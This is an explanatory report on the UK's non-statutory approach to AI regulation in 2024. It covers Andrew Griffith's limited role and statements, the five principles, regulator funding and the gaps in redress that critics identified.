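# Andrew Griffith and the UK's non-statutory approach to AI regulation in 2024

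## What did the UK government decide in February 2024, and what was Griffith's job?

On 6 February 2024 the UK government confirmed that it would not, for the time being, pass a law on artificial intelligence. Existing regulators, such as Ofcom for communications and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for personal data, would apply five general principles to AI under the powers they already had. The government promised over £100 million for AI research and for the regulators, and it put off binding requirements on the developers of the most capable models until it understood the risks better. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) contains the full decision and replies to a public consultation that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI policy, ran the year before.

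Andrew Griffith was then Minister of State for Science, Research and Innovation at DSIT. He did not sign the decision, and AI was not on his official list of duties. He was connected to the policy through research funding and the broader question of how rules should treat new technology.

### From the white paper to the response

DSIT had set out the policy nearly a year earlier, on 29 March 2023, in a white paper, a government document that proposes policy. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) has the same title as the 2024 paper, which responds to comments on it. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State in charge of DSIT, wrote in the 2023 foreword that "we do not intend to introduce new legislation" at first, because legislating too early could burden businesses. DSIT also cited a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, which had warned that rushed attempts to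 regulate AI could stifle innovation.

Companies had a different complaint, that the existing rules were confusing. DSIT gave the example of a fictional insurer that sets premiums by algorithm and may have to comply with data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law, with little guidance on how they fit together. To coordinate regulators, the white paper proposed a shared set of principles and a central government function that would monitor AI risks and look for gaps between regulators' remits. DSIT ruled out a new AI regulator because it thought one would add confusion and probably conflict with the existing expert regulators.

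The consultation ran from 29 March to 21 June 2023, according to the law firm RPC's *UK Government publishes response to AI White Paper consultation*, and drew 409 written responses. Officials also spoke to 364 people in roundtables, workshops and meetings. Nearly all respondents agreed that regulators were best placed to apply the principles, and over half thought the principles would cover the main risks if regulators implemented them effectively. But most said that people harmed by AI lacked adequate ways to get redress, and most favoured a legal duty on regulators to take the principles into account. Half agreed that the approach struck the right balance between supporting innovation, dealing with known risks and preparing for future ones.

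Donelan (2024) gave a more favourable account in a written statement to the House of Commons on the day of the response, calling the approach "common sense, pragmatic" and naming Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among its supporters. Those companies had reason to like a policy that did not yet place new legal duties on them. The consultation figures suggest more conditional support, with respondents broadly in favour of using existing regulators but with real doubts about whether those regulators could enforce the principles.

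*Publication of UK Government's Response to 2023 White Paper on AI Regulation* (2024), by the law firm Haynes Boone, notes that the government had meant to reply in autumn 2023. Before it did, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park at the start of November. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, stating their shared concern about the most advanced AI and their willingness to cooperate on making it safe. Leading developers also pledged to give priority access to their systems to the UK's new AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models.

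DSIT built the results of the summit into its response, so the February 2024 paper deals with two different problems. One is the ordinary use of AI in areas such as hiring, lending and medicine, which the government left to existing regulators. The other is what the government called highly capable general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do a wide variety of tasks at least as well as the most advanced models of the day. These models don't fit neatly within any single regulator's remit.

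### The five principles

DSIT described AI by two traits rather than writing a legal definition, which it expected to go out of date. AI systems are adaptive, meaning they learn patterns from data and can do things their programmers did not foresee. They are also autonomous, meaning some make decisions without a person's continuing control. Adaptivity makes results hard to explain, and autonomy makes it hard to say who is responsible for them. The five principles are largely a response to these two difficulties.

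Safety, security and robustness means that a system should work reliably and withstand attack throughout its life, and that the people responsible for it should keep looking for risks instead of checking once at launch. Appropriate transparency and explainability means that people should be able to learn how, when and for what purpose an organisation is using AI, and that those with a need to know should be able to understand how the system reaches its decisions. DSIT used "appropriate" because it wanted the amount of explanation to rise with the risk, and because it accepted that engineers cannot always explain a system's logic in terms a person could follow.

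The fairness principle says that AI systems should not undermine people's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes. The accountability and governance principle requires effective oversight of how organisations supply and use AI, with clear lines of responsibility from design to use. Under the contestability and redress principle, people should be able, where appropriate, to challenge an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

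The principles are too general for a company to follow as they stand, so each regulator has to work out what, say, fairness requires in its own field and publish guidance. The principles can also conflict. A company checking whether its algorithm treats different groups fairly may need sensitive personal data, but privacy rules give it good reason to be careful about holding such data. DSIT left regulators to decide which principle should take priority in such cases. Some respondents wanted human rights and sustainability added to the principles, but the government declined, arguing that the law already bound regulators on those matters.

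### What "non-statutory" means for a rejected job applicant

A statute is an Act of Parliament. Under the non-statutory approach, the government asked regulators to apply the principles using their powers under existing Acts, and Parliament passed no new ones. A case in DSIT's February 2024 response helps show what this approach leaves in place and what it leaves out.

In a fictional example, an accountancy firm called Count Your Pennies Ltd buys an off-the-shelf recruitment tool from a British company, Quantum Talent Technologies, to shortlist candidates from their application forms. A well-qualified applicant, Ms Smith, asks why the firm turned her down, gets an unsatisfactory answer and files a discrimination claim. An investigation shows that the tool discriminates. Quantum Talent had built the tool on a foundation model, a large general model that other companies adapt for their own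 products. The model's overseas developer had trained it on biased employment records.

Ms Smith does not need an AI law to bring her claim, and the legal protections and regulatory work described here would have existed without the five principles. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination whether a manager or software does the sifting, and Britain has specialist tribunals for employment disputes. Data protection law requires organisations to process personal data fairly and sets rules on fully automated decisions. The ICO enforces that law, can issue enforcement notices, and had already updated its AI guidance to cover fairness. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the equality regulator, was working with DSIT and the ICO on how to deal with biased AI systems.

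The principles were meant to add guidance. In the white paper, DSIT had used a similar example, Good AI Recruitment Limited, and imagined the two regulators working with the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate on joint advice for such firms. The advice could cover what to tell candidates, how to vet a supplier, how to test for bias and how to let people challenge a decision. A firm that followed it might well find the fault before Ms Smith applied, but if the firm ignored it, she would have only the same legal claims as before. The UK government acknowledged that the approach would not create "new rights or new routes to redress" at that stage.

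A regulator would also break no law simply by neglecting the principles. A due-regard duty, the measure most respondents favoured, would have changed this somewhat by requiring each regulator to show that it had taken the principles into account, though it could still conclude that its sector needed no action. In 2023 DSIT expected to introduce such a duty after a trial period, unless monitoring showed that the framework worked without one. By February 2024 the position was slightly unclear. The UK government wrote that it still anticipated the duty, but in the next paragraph it said it would evaluate whether the duty was necessary. It asked a number of regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024 to inform that decision.

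DSIT told the case because it shows a problem with how the law assigns liability. The law commonly holds the last company in the chain liable, here an accountancy firm that bought and used the product. In limited circumstances, Quantum Talent may also be liable. Equality law is hardest to apply to the developer whose training data caused the problem, although the developer may be best placed to fix it. DSIT acknowledged that this could lead to harmful outcomes and discourage firms from adopting AI, and the gap is part of its argument for eventual rules on developers. Ms Smith is also luckier than most real applicants would be, because she suspected something and brought a claim, and an investigation found the cause. Respondents to the consultation pointed out that people often cannot tell when AI has harmed them and that the cost of going to court deters many.

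### The contrast with the EU

The European Union took the opposite approach with its AI Act, then close to enactment, which is one law for all sectors and regulates AI tools by class of risk (*UK Government White Paper on AI*, a briefing on the 2023 proposals). Heywood (2024), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, contrasted this "top-down legislation" with the British plan for each regulator to act within its own area. DSIT objected to fixed classes because the same technology can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Software that spots superficial scratches on machinery at a power station is not high-risk merely because the power station is critical infrastructure, and a clothing retailer's chatbot does not need the rules that a similar chatbot would need in medical diagnosis. That is a fair point about classifying whole sectors, but the flexible approach means a company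 has to piece together its obligations from several regulators. The choice was also political. Donelan had presented the approach in 2023 as a freedom gained by leaving the EU, and the law firm Steptoe's *UK Articulates Pro-Innovation Approach to AI* described the UK as "one of the least regulatory major economies for AI", adding that advocates of Brexit had wanted this kind of difference.

### Who spoke for the policy

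Donelan was its main spokesperson. She wrote the forewords to both papers and made the written statement of 6 February. On the same day she answered questions from a House of Lords committee that had recently reported on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to the UK Parliament transcript, a member asked why DSIT had issued a statement the previous Friday rejecting the committee's findings, and Donelan replied that there was "a lot of commonality". Regulation Tomorrow reported that she and Bim Afolami, the Treasury minister for financial services, also signed letters asking regulators for their AI plans. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024) records that Donelan also replied when the Conservative MP Henry Smith asked in the Commons on 17 April what the department was doing to regulate AI.

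Two junior ministers shared the rest of the AI work. The UK government's *List of Ministerial Responsibilities* (2024), dated April, names Viscount Camrose as Minister for AI and Intellectual Property, supporting the government's AI programme in the House of Lords. Saqib Bhatti, Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy, supported it in the Commons, and his brief included the AI Safety Institute. Bhatti presented the response to the all-party parliamentary group on AI, an informal cross-party body, on 26 February, according to APPG AI (2024).

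Griffith outranked both of them, since a minister of state stands above a parliamentary under-secretary, but the April 2024 list does not include AI in his portfolio. He was responsible for the research system, including universities and public laboratories, and for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes most government research funding. He was also responsible for space, life sciences, quantum technology, engineering biology and Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The UK government's page for the post, *Minister of State (Minister for Science, Research and Innovation)*, lists the same duties. In July 2026, oversight of UKRI went to a minister in a new business and science department, according to the trade association techUK's *Chris McDonald named Science Minister at newly formed DBIST* (2026).

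Griffith held the post from 13 November 2023 to 5 July 2024, according to the UK government's *Andrew Griffith MP*. He arrived after the white paper, the consultation and the Bletchley summit, when his colleagues had already decided the main points of the policy. He was a chartered accountant who had spent most of a 27-year business career at the broadcaster Sky, where he became chief financial officer and then chief operating officer, according to One Giant Leap's *Andrew Griffith*. He entered Parliament as a Conservative in 2019 and held posts in Downing Street, the trade department and the Treasury before moving to DSIT.

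Griffith's brief overlapped with the AI policy in two areas. As part of the February 2024 package, UKRI promised to use its future spending on AI research to help build regulators' skills. Griffith was also responsible for the "regulation of innovation", a general remit that included the Regulatory Horizons Council, whose report on innovation-friendly regulation DSIT had cited in support of its principles-based approach. This remit gave him good reason to speak about how regulation affects new industries, including AI. Donelan was responsible for decisions about the AI framework itself, and Camrose and Bhatti supported her in the two Houses.

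## What did Griffith himself say in defence of the approach?

Griffith said very little about the non-statutory approach itself. Three short remarks come closest to a defence: one to a newspaper in November 2023, one at a conference in Riyadh in March 2024, and one at a property consultancy's event during the general election campaign that June. He did not explain in any of them why existing regulators should apply the five principles without a new Act of Parliament. His other statements about AI were mostly about research, skills and computing, the subjects in his brief.

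### The first weeks in the job

On 15 November 2023, two days after Griffith became minister, the Conservative MP Elliot Colburn asked in the Commons how the government would give young people in Carshalton and Wallington the skills they needed for the "revolution in AI". According to Parallel Parliament, Griffith replied that the government was spending millions on scholarships, PhD placements and fellowships in technologies such as AI and quantum. Those schemes would help future researchers more than the typical school leaver, and his answer had no bearing on regulation.

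At the same session, Labour's Chi Onwurah complained that some new green products had to satisfy 11 regulators, and asked Griffith to adopt Labour's plan for a regulatory innovation office. Companies had made much the same complaint about AI. Griffith thanked Onwurah and spoke about science and net zero but did not respond to the proposal.

A week later he took two sets of intellectual property regulations through a Commons committee, where the MP for Reading East raised AI training. The exchange appears in Parallel Parliament's *Hospitality Sector* (2025), a collection of Griffith's contributions named after a later debate. AI training is contentious among writers and artists because developers train models on large amounts of copyrighted work. Griffith called the issue "very important", promised to write to the MP, and said the department would continue to engage on it, but he took no position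 on what developers should be allowed to do.

In the same debate Griffith said it was "more important to be right than to be fast in this domain". He was explaining a delay to intellectual property rules, not the government's decision to wait before passing an AI law. The Labour MP Ian Lavery had asked when the government would settle its rules on the exhaustion of intellectual property rights, which determine when the owner of a copyright or patent loses control over the resale of a product, and Griffith could not give a date.

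His most direct comment on AI regulation came later that month, in an interview at the government's Global Investment Summit at Hampton Court Palace. City A.M.'s *Firmer AI rules could deliver investment boost, says science minister* quotes him as saying "you need some regulation, some guardrails" to make AI "investable at scale". He thought a shortage of capital was "rarely the limiting factor" for new technologies and that firms needed more regulatory certainty. As in other industries, an investor who cannot tell what rules a product will have to meet in five years may decline to fund it, even if the product is good and the money is available.

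City A.M. contrasted this with Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, who had ruled out legislation in the "short term" a week earlier and warned that premature regulation risked "stifling innovation". Griffith was worried instead about having too few rules. But the two ministers did not strictly contradict each other, because guardrails can take the form of guidance from existing regulators, and Griffith did not call for an Act. The headline's "firmer AI rules" went further than the words the newspaper quoted.

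On the same day, DSIT announced three regulatory sandboxes, schemes that let firms test new products under controlled conditions before launch. They covered drones, other aviation technology and self-piloting boats. Griffith took a similar position on engineering biology, the design of products from living systems, in a written statement of 5 December. He wrote that governments would need "sensible, proportionate precautions" and that dealing with ethical questions would help to earn public trust. The statement listed AI among five critical technologies but did not discuss how to regulate it.

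### After the February response

After announcing the response, Donelan (2024) continued to answer for it in the Commons. On 21 February, she took a question from Labour's Rebecca Long Bailey about whether regulators had the capacity and coordination to apply the AI principles, while Griffith answered questions on women in science, the space workforce and medical technology. The same split occurred on 17 April, when Parallel Parliament records Griffith praising a Kettering company that recycles circuit boards.

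In a debate on animal testing on 19 February, Griffith spoke about the failings of regulators. He said that any licensing system runs the danger of "incumbent thinking", although he was careful not to say that the animal-testing system had fallen into it. He told MPs that the Home Office would review the usual five-year length of licences because the technology was changing so fast, and that making researchers reapply more often might bring more challenge into the system. DSIT, by contrast, treated rapid change in AI as a reason not to legislate yet. The two positions are compatible, since animal research already had a licensing law that ministers could adjust and AI had none, but Griffith evidently did not think that a fast-moving field always called for lighter rules.

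A week later, on 26 February, he gave evidence to MPs on the Scottish Affairs Committee (*Science and Scotland*, 2024). The Conservative MP Douglas Ross asked what he would recommend to Scottish universities and other institutions about the growth of AI, and what the government had learned from other countries. Griffith said AI offered "enormous opportunities" and used climate change as his example. He thought much of that problem came down to wasting resources, and that an algorithm might allocate them better or help to develop lighter materials. He credited the Bletchley summit with putting the UK at the forefront of promoting responsible use of AI and reducing its risks. He also wanted schools to give more attention to science and maths.

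The hearing took place less than three weeks after the government published its response, but Griffith did not mention the response, the five principles or the regulators. He also did not offer the international comparison Ross had asked for. The question was broad enough to allow an answer about opportunities, but a minister keen to promote the new framework could easily have mentioned it. UK Parliament lists committee transcripts for Griffith's post under 27 February, the day after this hearing, and 14 May, but does not name the witnesses.

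After the response, Griffith came closest to a personal defence in a keynote at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh. Griffith (2024), in *Science Minister speech at LEAP '24, Riyadh*, said that government was responsible for making sure regulators gave innovative businesses "clarity and certainty". He recalled from his own career the frustration of having a good idea held up by "clunky rules, risk averse regulators or out-of-date laws". "Good regulation should encourage innovation, not stifle it", he said, "even as we refuse to compromise on safety." He said the right balance could give people the certainty to invest, citing the UK's approach to the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced models) and the Bletchley summit.

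The example covers only half of the policy. The Bletchley summit dealt with the most advanced models, and Griffith did not mention everyday uses of AI, such as the recruitment tool that rejected the fictional Ms Smith. He also did not explain how the summit had made investors more certain, and the connection is far from obvious. A developer reading the response would have learned that binding requirements were likely at some point, but not when they would come or exactly what they would be. Griffith's comment on AI was one sentence in a speech mainly about research cooperation with Saudi Arabia, on which he had signed an agreement that day.

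Several statements from April and May 2024 look more relevant than they are:

- On 24 April Griffith promised a reply to the Regulatory Horizons Council, the advisory body in his brief, but its report was about space.
- On 8 May he gave the Commons a statement on the Intellectual Property Office that described AI as one of the UK's strengths. He was repeating a statement that Camrose had made in the House of Lords, so the words are Camrose's.
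- On 16 May he answered a written question about whether ministers had received advice on their equality duties in relation to three policies, one of them the National AI Strategy. Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2024) shows that his answer dealt only with the Science and Technology Framework, a general plan for research and industry.

Parallel Parliament reproduces a written answer about the £10 million promised to regulators for AI skills and tools, but it is also unclear which minister gave it. The answer can be attributed to DSIT, but not to Griffith.

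Griffith spoke about AI twice at science questions on 22 May. When the Conservative MP Theresa Villiers asked whether the research budget could help to cut NHS waiting lists, he pointed to £15.5 million for AI in radiotherapy, which he said located cancer cells two and a half times more quickly. He also opened the session's general questions because Donelan was in South Korea for the AI Seoul summit, the successor to the Bletchley summit. He told MPs she was there to build on Britain's leadership in tackling the risks of AI, then moved straight on to research spending and an attack on Labour.

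### Brexit and "regulatory agile" Britain

On 18 June, during the election campaign, Griffith spoke at a conference run by the property consultancy Bidwells. Matt Allen, who works on plans for a science cluster linking Oxford and Cambridge, asked him whether Brexit had helped the UK to become a science superpower. Griffith replied that it had, partly because the UK could now set its own rules (*Making the UK a Scientific Superpower*). He said that Canada, which sits beside a much larger market, does not expect the US Congress to make its laws.

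Griffith listed "how you think about artificial intelligence" as one example of this freedom, along with gene editing and animal welfare. He did not want to diverge from the EU for its own sake. But he thought a country without the largest market could compete by being "regulatory agile", and he saw the UK's real rivals as places like Boston, Singapore and Riyadh.

Of Griffith's three remarks, this one fits the non-statutory approach best, since regulators can usually revise guidance faster than Parliament can amend an Act. The example he developed was about insurance. He said that changes to the rules inherited from the EU would lead insurers to invest an extra £100 billion by 2031. He gave no details about AI and did not name anything an AI company could do in Britain but not in the EU. A British company that sells AI products in the EU has to follow EU rules there anyway.

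Griffith also called for "a greater tolerance of risk-taking" in the speech, adding that "without risk, there is no innovation". He was talking about failure in research and business, and above all about a public sector he found too cautious, rather than about AI safety. That month, at the annual conference of the Centre for Science and Policy in Cambridge, he similarly listed encouraging the public sector to take risks among the challenges ahead. Bradbury (2024), in *CSaP Annual Conference*, reports that an audience member asked a later panel, which did not include Griffith, whether the UK could act as a regulator or international broker for AI.

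### In opposition

After the Conservatives lost the election in July 2024, Labour's Peter Kyle replaced Donelan as science secretary and Griffith became his shadow. Labour said in the King's Speech on 17 July that it intended to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. Five days later, Griffith asked in written questions whether Kyle had discussed the merits of AI legislation with cabinet colleagues, the EU's AI Act with European counterparts, and expanded AI regulation with the United States (Beyond the Vote, *Written questions by Griffith*).

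DSIT answered that it would consult publicly before bringing forward a law aimed at "a handful of companies", and that it would work with the EU, the US and others on the rules. Griffith also asked when Labour would set up its Regulatory Innovation Office, the idea he had passed over in November, and whether the government would publish an AI strategy. As an opposition spokesman, he may have been trying to expose a weak plan or simply to find out what the plan was. His questions do not amount to a case against legislation, and he did not mention his own government's approach in any of them.

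He had a better opportunity on 2 September, when he replied for the Conservatives in a Commons debate on technology in public services. He praised the previous government's use of AI in the NHS and urged Kyle to stand up to trade unions that might resist new technology, but did not mention Labour's proposed AI law. Much of the speech concerned Kyle's appointment of a senior civil servant with links to Labour, until a Liberal Democrat MP asked whether Griffith had any opinions on the subject of the debate.

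The sharpest exchange was about a £1.3 billion supercomputer project that Labour had cancelled. In February, before the cancellation, Griffith had told the Scottish committee that Edinburgh would host an exascale machine, which could perform at least a billion billion calculations a second, and that start-ups could use it without building their own. He now said it would have helped AI, medical and climate research, and that the University of Edinburgh had already invested £30 million. When he described the project as "fully costed", Kyle asked whether it had also been fully funded.

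Griffith said the computer could have been funded, because UKRI, the research funding body he had overseen, received nearly £9 billion a year and the Conservative manifesto would have increased that. Kyle objected that the project had been announced in a Budget before the manifesto existed, without "one penny allocated". Griffith then argued that the computer had not depended on a budget increase. He said Donelan had told UKRI in writing that it was a priority, and UKRI could have paid for it from existing resources. He was probably right that UKRI could have afforded a cost spread over many years. But he did not identify any money set aside for it, and without an increase in funding UKRI would have had to spend less on other research.

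Griffith later became shadow business and trade secretary and shifted his focus to business policy. Of the 508 written questions that Beyond the Vote counts, 240 went to the business department and 89 to DSIT. In a debate on pubs and hotels in September 2025, he told MPs that "it is often best for the state to stay out of the way". This is blunter than his call for guardrails two years before, but he was criticising taxes and employment law, so it would be unfair to treat it as a change of mind about AI.

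### Griffith's own arguments and the government's

In person, Griffith argued that some regulation makes AI easier to invest in, that good rules can support innovation without weakening safety, and that Britain can gain by setting its own rules outside the EU. The first two arguments could equally support an AI law. A statute with clear duties might even give investors more certainty than guidance from several regulators. Only the third argument, about agility, favours the non-statutory approach, and he applied it to AI in just half a sentence.

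Griffith's colleagues and the department made the fuller case. SCL's *UK government publishes response to AI White Paper* quotes the response's commitment to avoiding "unnecessary blanket rules". DSIT also argued for relying on existing regulators and delaying binding requirements. Donelan forecast that the British AI market would be worth over $1 trillion by 2035. Under the convention of collective responsibility, ministers publicly support the government's agreed policy or resign, so Griffith backed all of this by staying in office, but that does not show which of these arguments he found convincing.

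## Could existing regulators do the job with the money and powers they had?

Existing regulators could do only part of the job. They had legal powers over many uses of AI, and some were already using them by February 2024. But the £10 million the government promised for their AI skills was a small sum, and the first traceable awards came in September 2025. MPs and peers were still finding gaps in redress in 2026.

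### Why DSIT trusted the regulators

DSIT's case began with the idea that the danger of an AI system depends mostly on what people use it for. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2025) has considered how companies might use AI to read radiographs, which reveal flaws inside welds. An inspector who knows what a cracked weld can do in a nuclear plant can judge how many cracks the software may safely miss. A new AI regulator would have to learn that from scratch, along with lending, medicines and school exams.

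A nuclear inspector may know little about machine learning. The UK government acknowledged in its February 2024 response that some regulators had the right expertise in place while others were "less prepared". It also accepted that regulators could not manage alone, because some risks fall under several of them and others fall into gaps between their remits.

DSIT created the central function, an internal team with no legal powers over companies, to deal with these problems. It recruited specialists in data science, engineering, economics and law to watch for AI risks across the economy, and planned a shared risk register for regulators and government departments. DSIT also promised to review regulators' existing powers for gaps, and to set up a steering committee of officials and regulators by spring 2024. DSIT's AI staff grew from about 20 in February 2023 to over 160 by the end of that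 year, but that total includes the AI Safety Institute.

Ministers wrote to regulators asking them to set out by 30 April 2024 what they were doing about the five principles, what AI risks they saw in their sectors, how their current skills compared with what they needed, and what they would do over the next 12 months. The skills comparison was probably the most useful request, since it could show where extra money would help most. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Viscount Camrose explained in April that the white paper and response had not referred to specific regulators because AI was relevant to so many of them. He encouraged all regulators to consider the principles, but those that received no letter had no deadline.

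DSIT funded the AI and Digital Hub, a pilot advice service for businesses. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the ICO and Ofcom ran it through their joint body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). A start-up whose app used personal data to recommend investments could put its questions to the hub instead of approaching the FCA and the ICO separately. The advice was free and informal, according to Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence UK Regulatory Outlook May 2024* (2024). The service could help willing companies comply, but it did not help regulators act against unwilling ones.

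The UK government's press release on the response, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, quotes industry figures who supported the model. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind praised a "hub and spoke model" that would draw on regulators' knowledge of their fields, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere, welcomed an approach based on principles and context. The government picked these quotations, so they are weak evidence of what the industry as a whole thought. Even in this selection, Julian David of techUK attached conditions to his support. He wanted the government to deliver the money quickly, get the central function running and identify the gaps in the regulatory system, which is close to what the critics wanted.

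### What the "over £100 million" paid for

Regulators were due to receive about a tenth of the package.

| Sum | Purpose | Source of the money, where the government named one |
|---|---|---|
| £10 million | AI skills and tools for regulators | Described as "new funding" |
| £80 million | Nine research hubs | None named |
| £9 million | Research partnership with the United States on responsible AI | International Science Partnerships Fund |
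| £2 million | Research on responsible AI in areas such as policing and education | Arts and Humanities Research Council |
| £19 million | 21 projects to develop trustworthy AI products | UKRI's Technology Missions Fund |

These sums come to £120 million, or £101 million without the last one, so either total would justify the headline figure. PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks* reported that the package was "existing funding". That is clearly right for the £19 million, which UKRI took from a programme the government had already announced, and the £9 million also came from an established fund. The £10 million is harder to classify because DSIT may have moved it from elsewhere in its budget, which would make it new money for the regulators but not an increase in public spending.

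The research hubs were the largest item, funded through UKRI, which Griffith oversaw. Their researchers would apply AI to problems in healthcare, chemistry, mathematics and the design of electronics that use less power. University hubs cannot demand a company's records, open an investigation or issue a fine, and their grants do not fund the ICO staff who can.

DSIT expected regulators to benefit indirectly from UKRI's promise to link them with the AI researchers it funds. A regulator investigating a biased recruitment tool might get help from an academic who knows how to test such tools. The regulator would still need its own staff to choose the case, gather the evidence and defend the decision if the company appealed.

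### Was £10 million enough?

DSIT said it would work with regulators to find the most promising uses for the £10 million. In a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, it said it expected to launch the fund in summer 2024 and allocate the money during that financial year and the next. The UK has roughly 95 regulators, so an equal split, which DSIT never planned, would have given each about £105,000. Over two years, that is about £53,000 a year, or perhaps one specialist's salary.

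The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, called the £10 million for regulators "clearly insufficient" in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published on 28 May 2024. It divided the money among the 14 regulators that, by its count, ministers had asked for plans. Each would get about £714,000, which the committee put at 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover.

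The comparison with Microsoft is not very informative, because a regulator doesn't need an income anywhere near that of the companies it oversees. The regulators themselves gave the committee better evidence. Melanie Dawes, the chief executive of Ofcom, told it that the Treasury had held Ofcom's spending cap flat in cash terms for many years, and that Ofcom would need new resources if the government asked it to do more on AI. Ofcom was also taking on many new duties under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethics, had heard from other regulators that tight budgets limited how fast and how widely they could respond to AI.

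Party politics does not explain the verdict. Six of the committee's 11 members were Conservatives, including its chair, Greg Clark. In February Clark had defended the government's approach, telling PoliticsHome that the EU was legislating before it knew exactly what legislation it needed.

Donelan and Sarah Munby, her department's most senior official, told the committee that the government would keep supporting regulators as required. The government could also point out that the £10 million was never the whole budget for regulating AI. The FCA, for example, is funded entirely by fees from financial firms and can spend some of that income on AI. But this answer is not reasonable for Ofcom, which also charges fees but cannot spend above its cap. The committee suggested that the next government consider a one-off or annual levy on industry to pay for regulators' work on AI.

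### The missing duty on regulators

Money would not oblige a regulator to act on the principles. On 21 February 2024, Rebecca Long Bailey, who sat on the same committee, asked Donelan about regulators' capacity. Donelan pointed to the central function and the £10 million. Long Bailey reminded her that the government had said it expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles, and asked whether and when she would legislate for it and what would inform the decision.

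Donelan did not answer either part. According to Parallel Parliament, she said that the risks of AI were still emerging, that the government had an "agile, sector-specific approach", and that the Opposition wanted legislation "on an area they do not understand". Her department, DSIT, had given a better reply two weeks earlier in the response, which said the decision would depend partly on the regulators' April plans, DSIT's review of their powers and its wider thinking about AI legislation. DSIT argued that a non-statutory approach was easier to adapt while the department was still building the system.

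That is a sensible reason to wait a year or two, since a badly worded duty could have regulators producing paperwork on AI in sectors where it hardly matters. But waiting meant that Parliament could not close any gap found by the review of powers until after the election. The committee had argued in August 2023 that the government's commitment to the duty was enough on its own to justify a short AI bill that November. By May 2024 it said no time remained before the election to change any regulator's powers.

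Some critics wanted more than a due-regard duty. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told PoliticsHome that the regulators had "no teeth" and that technology firms did not have to follow their guidelines. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, said that "only hard rules" could give companies a reason to comply. A due-regard duty would not have answered either objection, because it would have bound regulators rather than companies. Clement-Jones overstated the problem, since the ICO could already take action against a company whose use of AI broke data protection law.

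### Uses that fall between regulators

Several regulators may each deal with part of a harm while none is responsible for all of it. Birtwistle told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that "AI is regulated in the UK, but only incidentally and not well", and described "big gaps" in coverage, according to Computer Weekly. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers, calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused". Its examples include software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and tools for profiling prisoners that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people.

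In 2024 DSIT said the central function would look for such gaps. Clark welcomed this, and Dawes had told his committee that she favoured a government team with that task. But DSIT could not extend a regulator's legal remit to fill a gap without Parliament. Overlaps are a little easier to resolve, since regulators can agree among themselves who will lead a case. DSIT had proposed that the steering committee be a forum for sharing knowledge and coordinating work. The Commons committee wanted it to have the authority to direct regulators where necessary, while respecting their independence.

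The dispute over training AI on copyrighted work showed another limit of working without new law. Rights holders wanted to keep control of their work, while developers said they needed easy access to a wide range of good data. The Intellectual Property Office, the government body for copyright and patents, brought them together to write a voluntary code. In its February 2024 response, the government admitted that the two sides would be unable to agree on one. Ministers from DSIT and the culture department took over the talks and promised to explore ways for rights holders to find out whether developers had used their work.

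A voluntary code needs both sides to prefer a deal to the status quo, and a developer that already has the data has little reason to start paying for it. The government could argue that the talks had been useful and that a rushed law might have hurt one industry to help the other. SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026) shows that, more than two years after Griffith promised MPs continued engagement, a House of Lords committee was still describing widespread unlicensed use of protected works and limited transparency. The committee did not think copyright law itself was out of date.

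### The April 2024 plans

Twelve regulators published plans on 30 April, according to the trade association techUK, and the ICO published its own the next day. TechUK called the plans a "litmus test" of whether the government could deliver its approach. The UK government's *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024) lists all 13 regulators, from the Bank of England to the exams regulator Ofqual, and says the government will review their plans.

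According to Pinsent Masons, the ICO planned to report on its dealings with suppliers of AI recruitment tools, and to look at AI in future audits of education technology and of services such as youth prisons. This work might catch the faulty tool in DSIT's fictional case before it turned down more applicants like Ms Smith. The medicines regulator (MHRA) was beginning to prototype AI products for its own use, according to Mondaq's *MHRA sets out its AI regulatory strategy*. It also expected AI to change how companies develop medicines and design clinical trials, and said its approval procedures would have to keep up.

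Other regulators were much less prepared. Ofgem, the energy regulator, was only starting its work on AI, according to the legal briefing on Mondaq. Hausfeld's *Will the UK shift its regulatory approach to AI in 2024?* (2024) concluded from the plans that regulators were worried about AI causing harm unless certain frameworks were in place. The plans made these differences public, as ministers had asked. However, each regulator was assessing its own readiness, and few organisations readily admit that they cannot do their job.

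### What happened to the £10 million

The fund was due to launch in the summer of 2024, when the Conservatives lost the election. The awards that can be traced came more than a year later, from Labour's AI Capability Fund. The UK government press release *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* (3 September 2025) announced £2.7 million for regulators' AI capability. By January 2026, the government's progress report *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) put the Capability Fund at £3.6 million.

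None of these announcements connects the fund to the £10 million promised in 2024. If the Capability Fund is that money under a new name, about £6.4 million remains unexplained. The progress report also mentions £8.9 million from the Regulators' Pioneer Fund. That scheme already existed and had paid for an earlier nuclear AI project, so the £8.9 million cannot simply be counted towards the £10 million.

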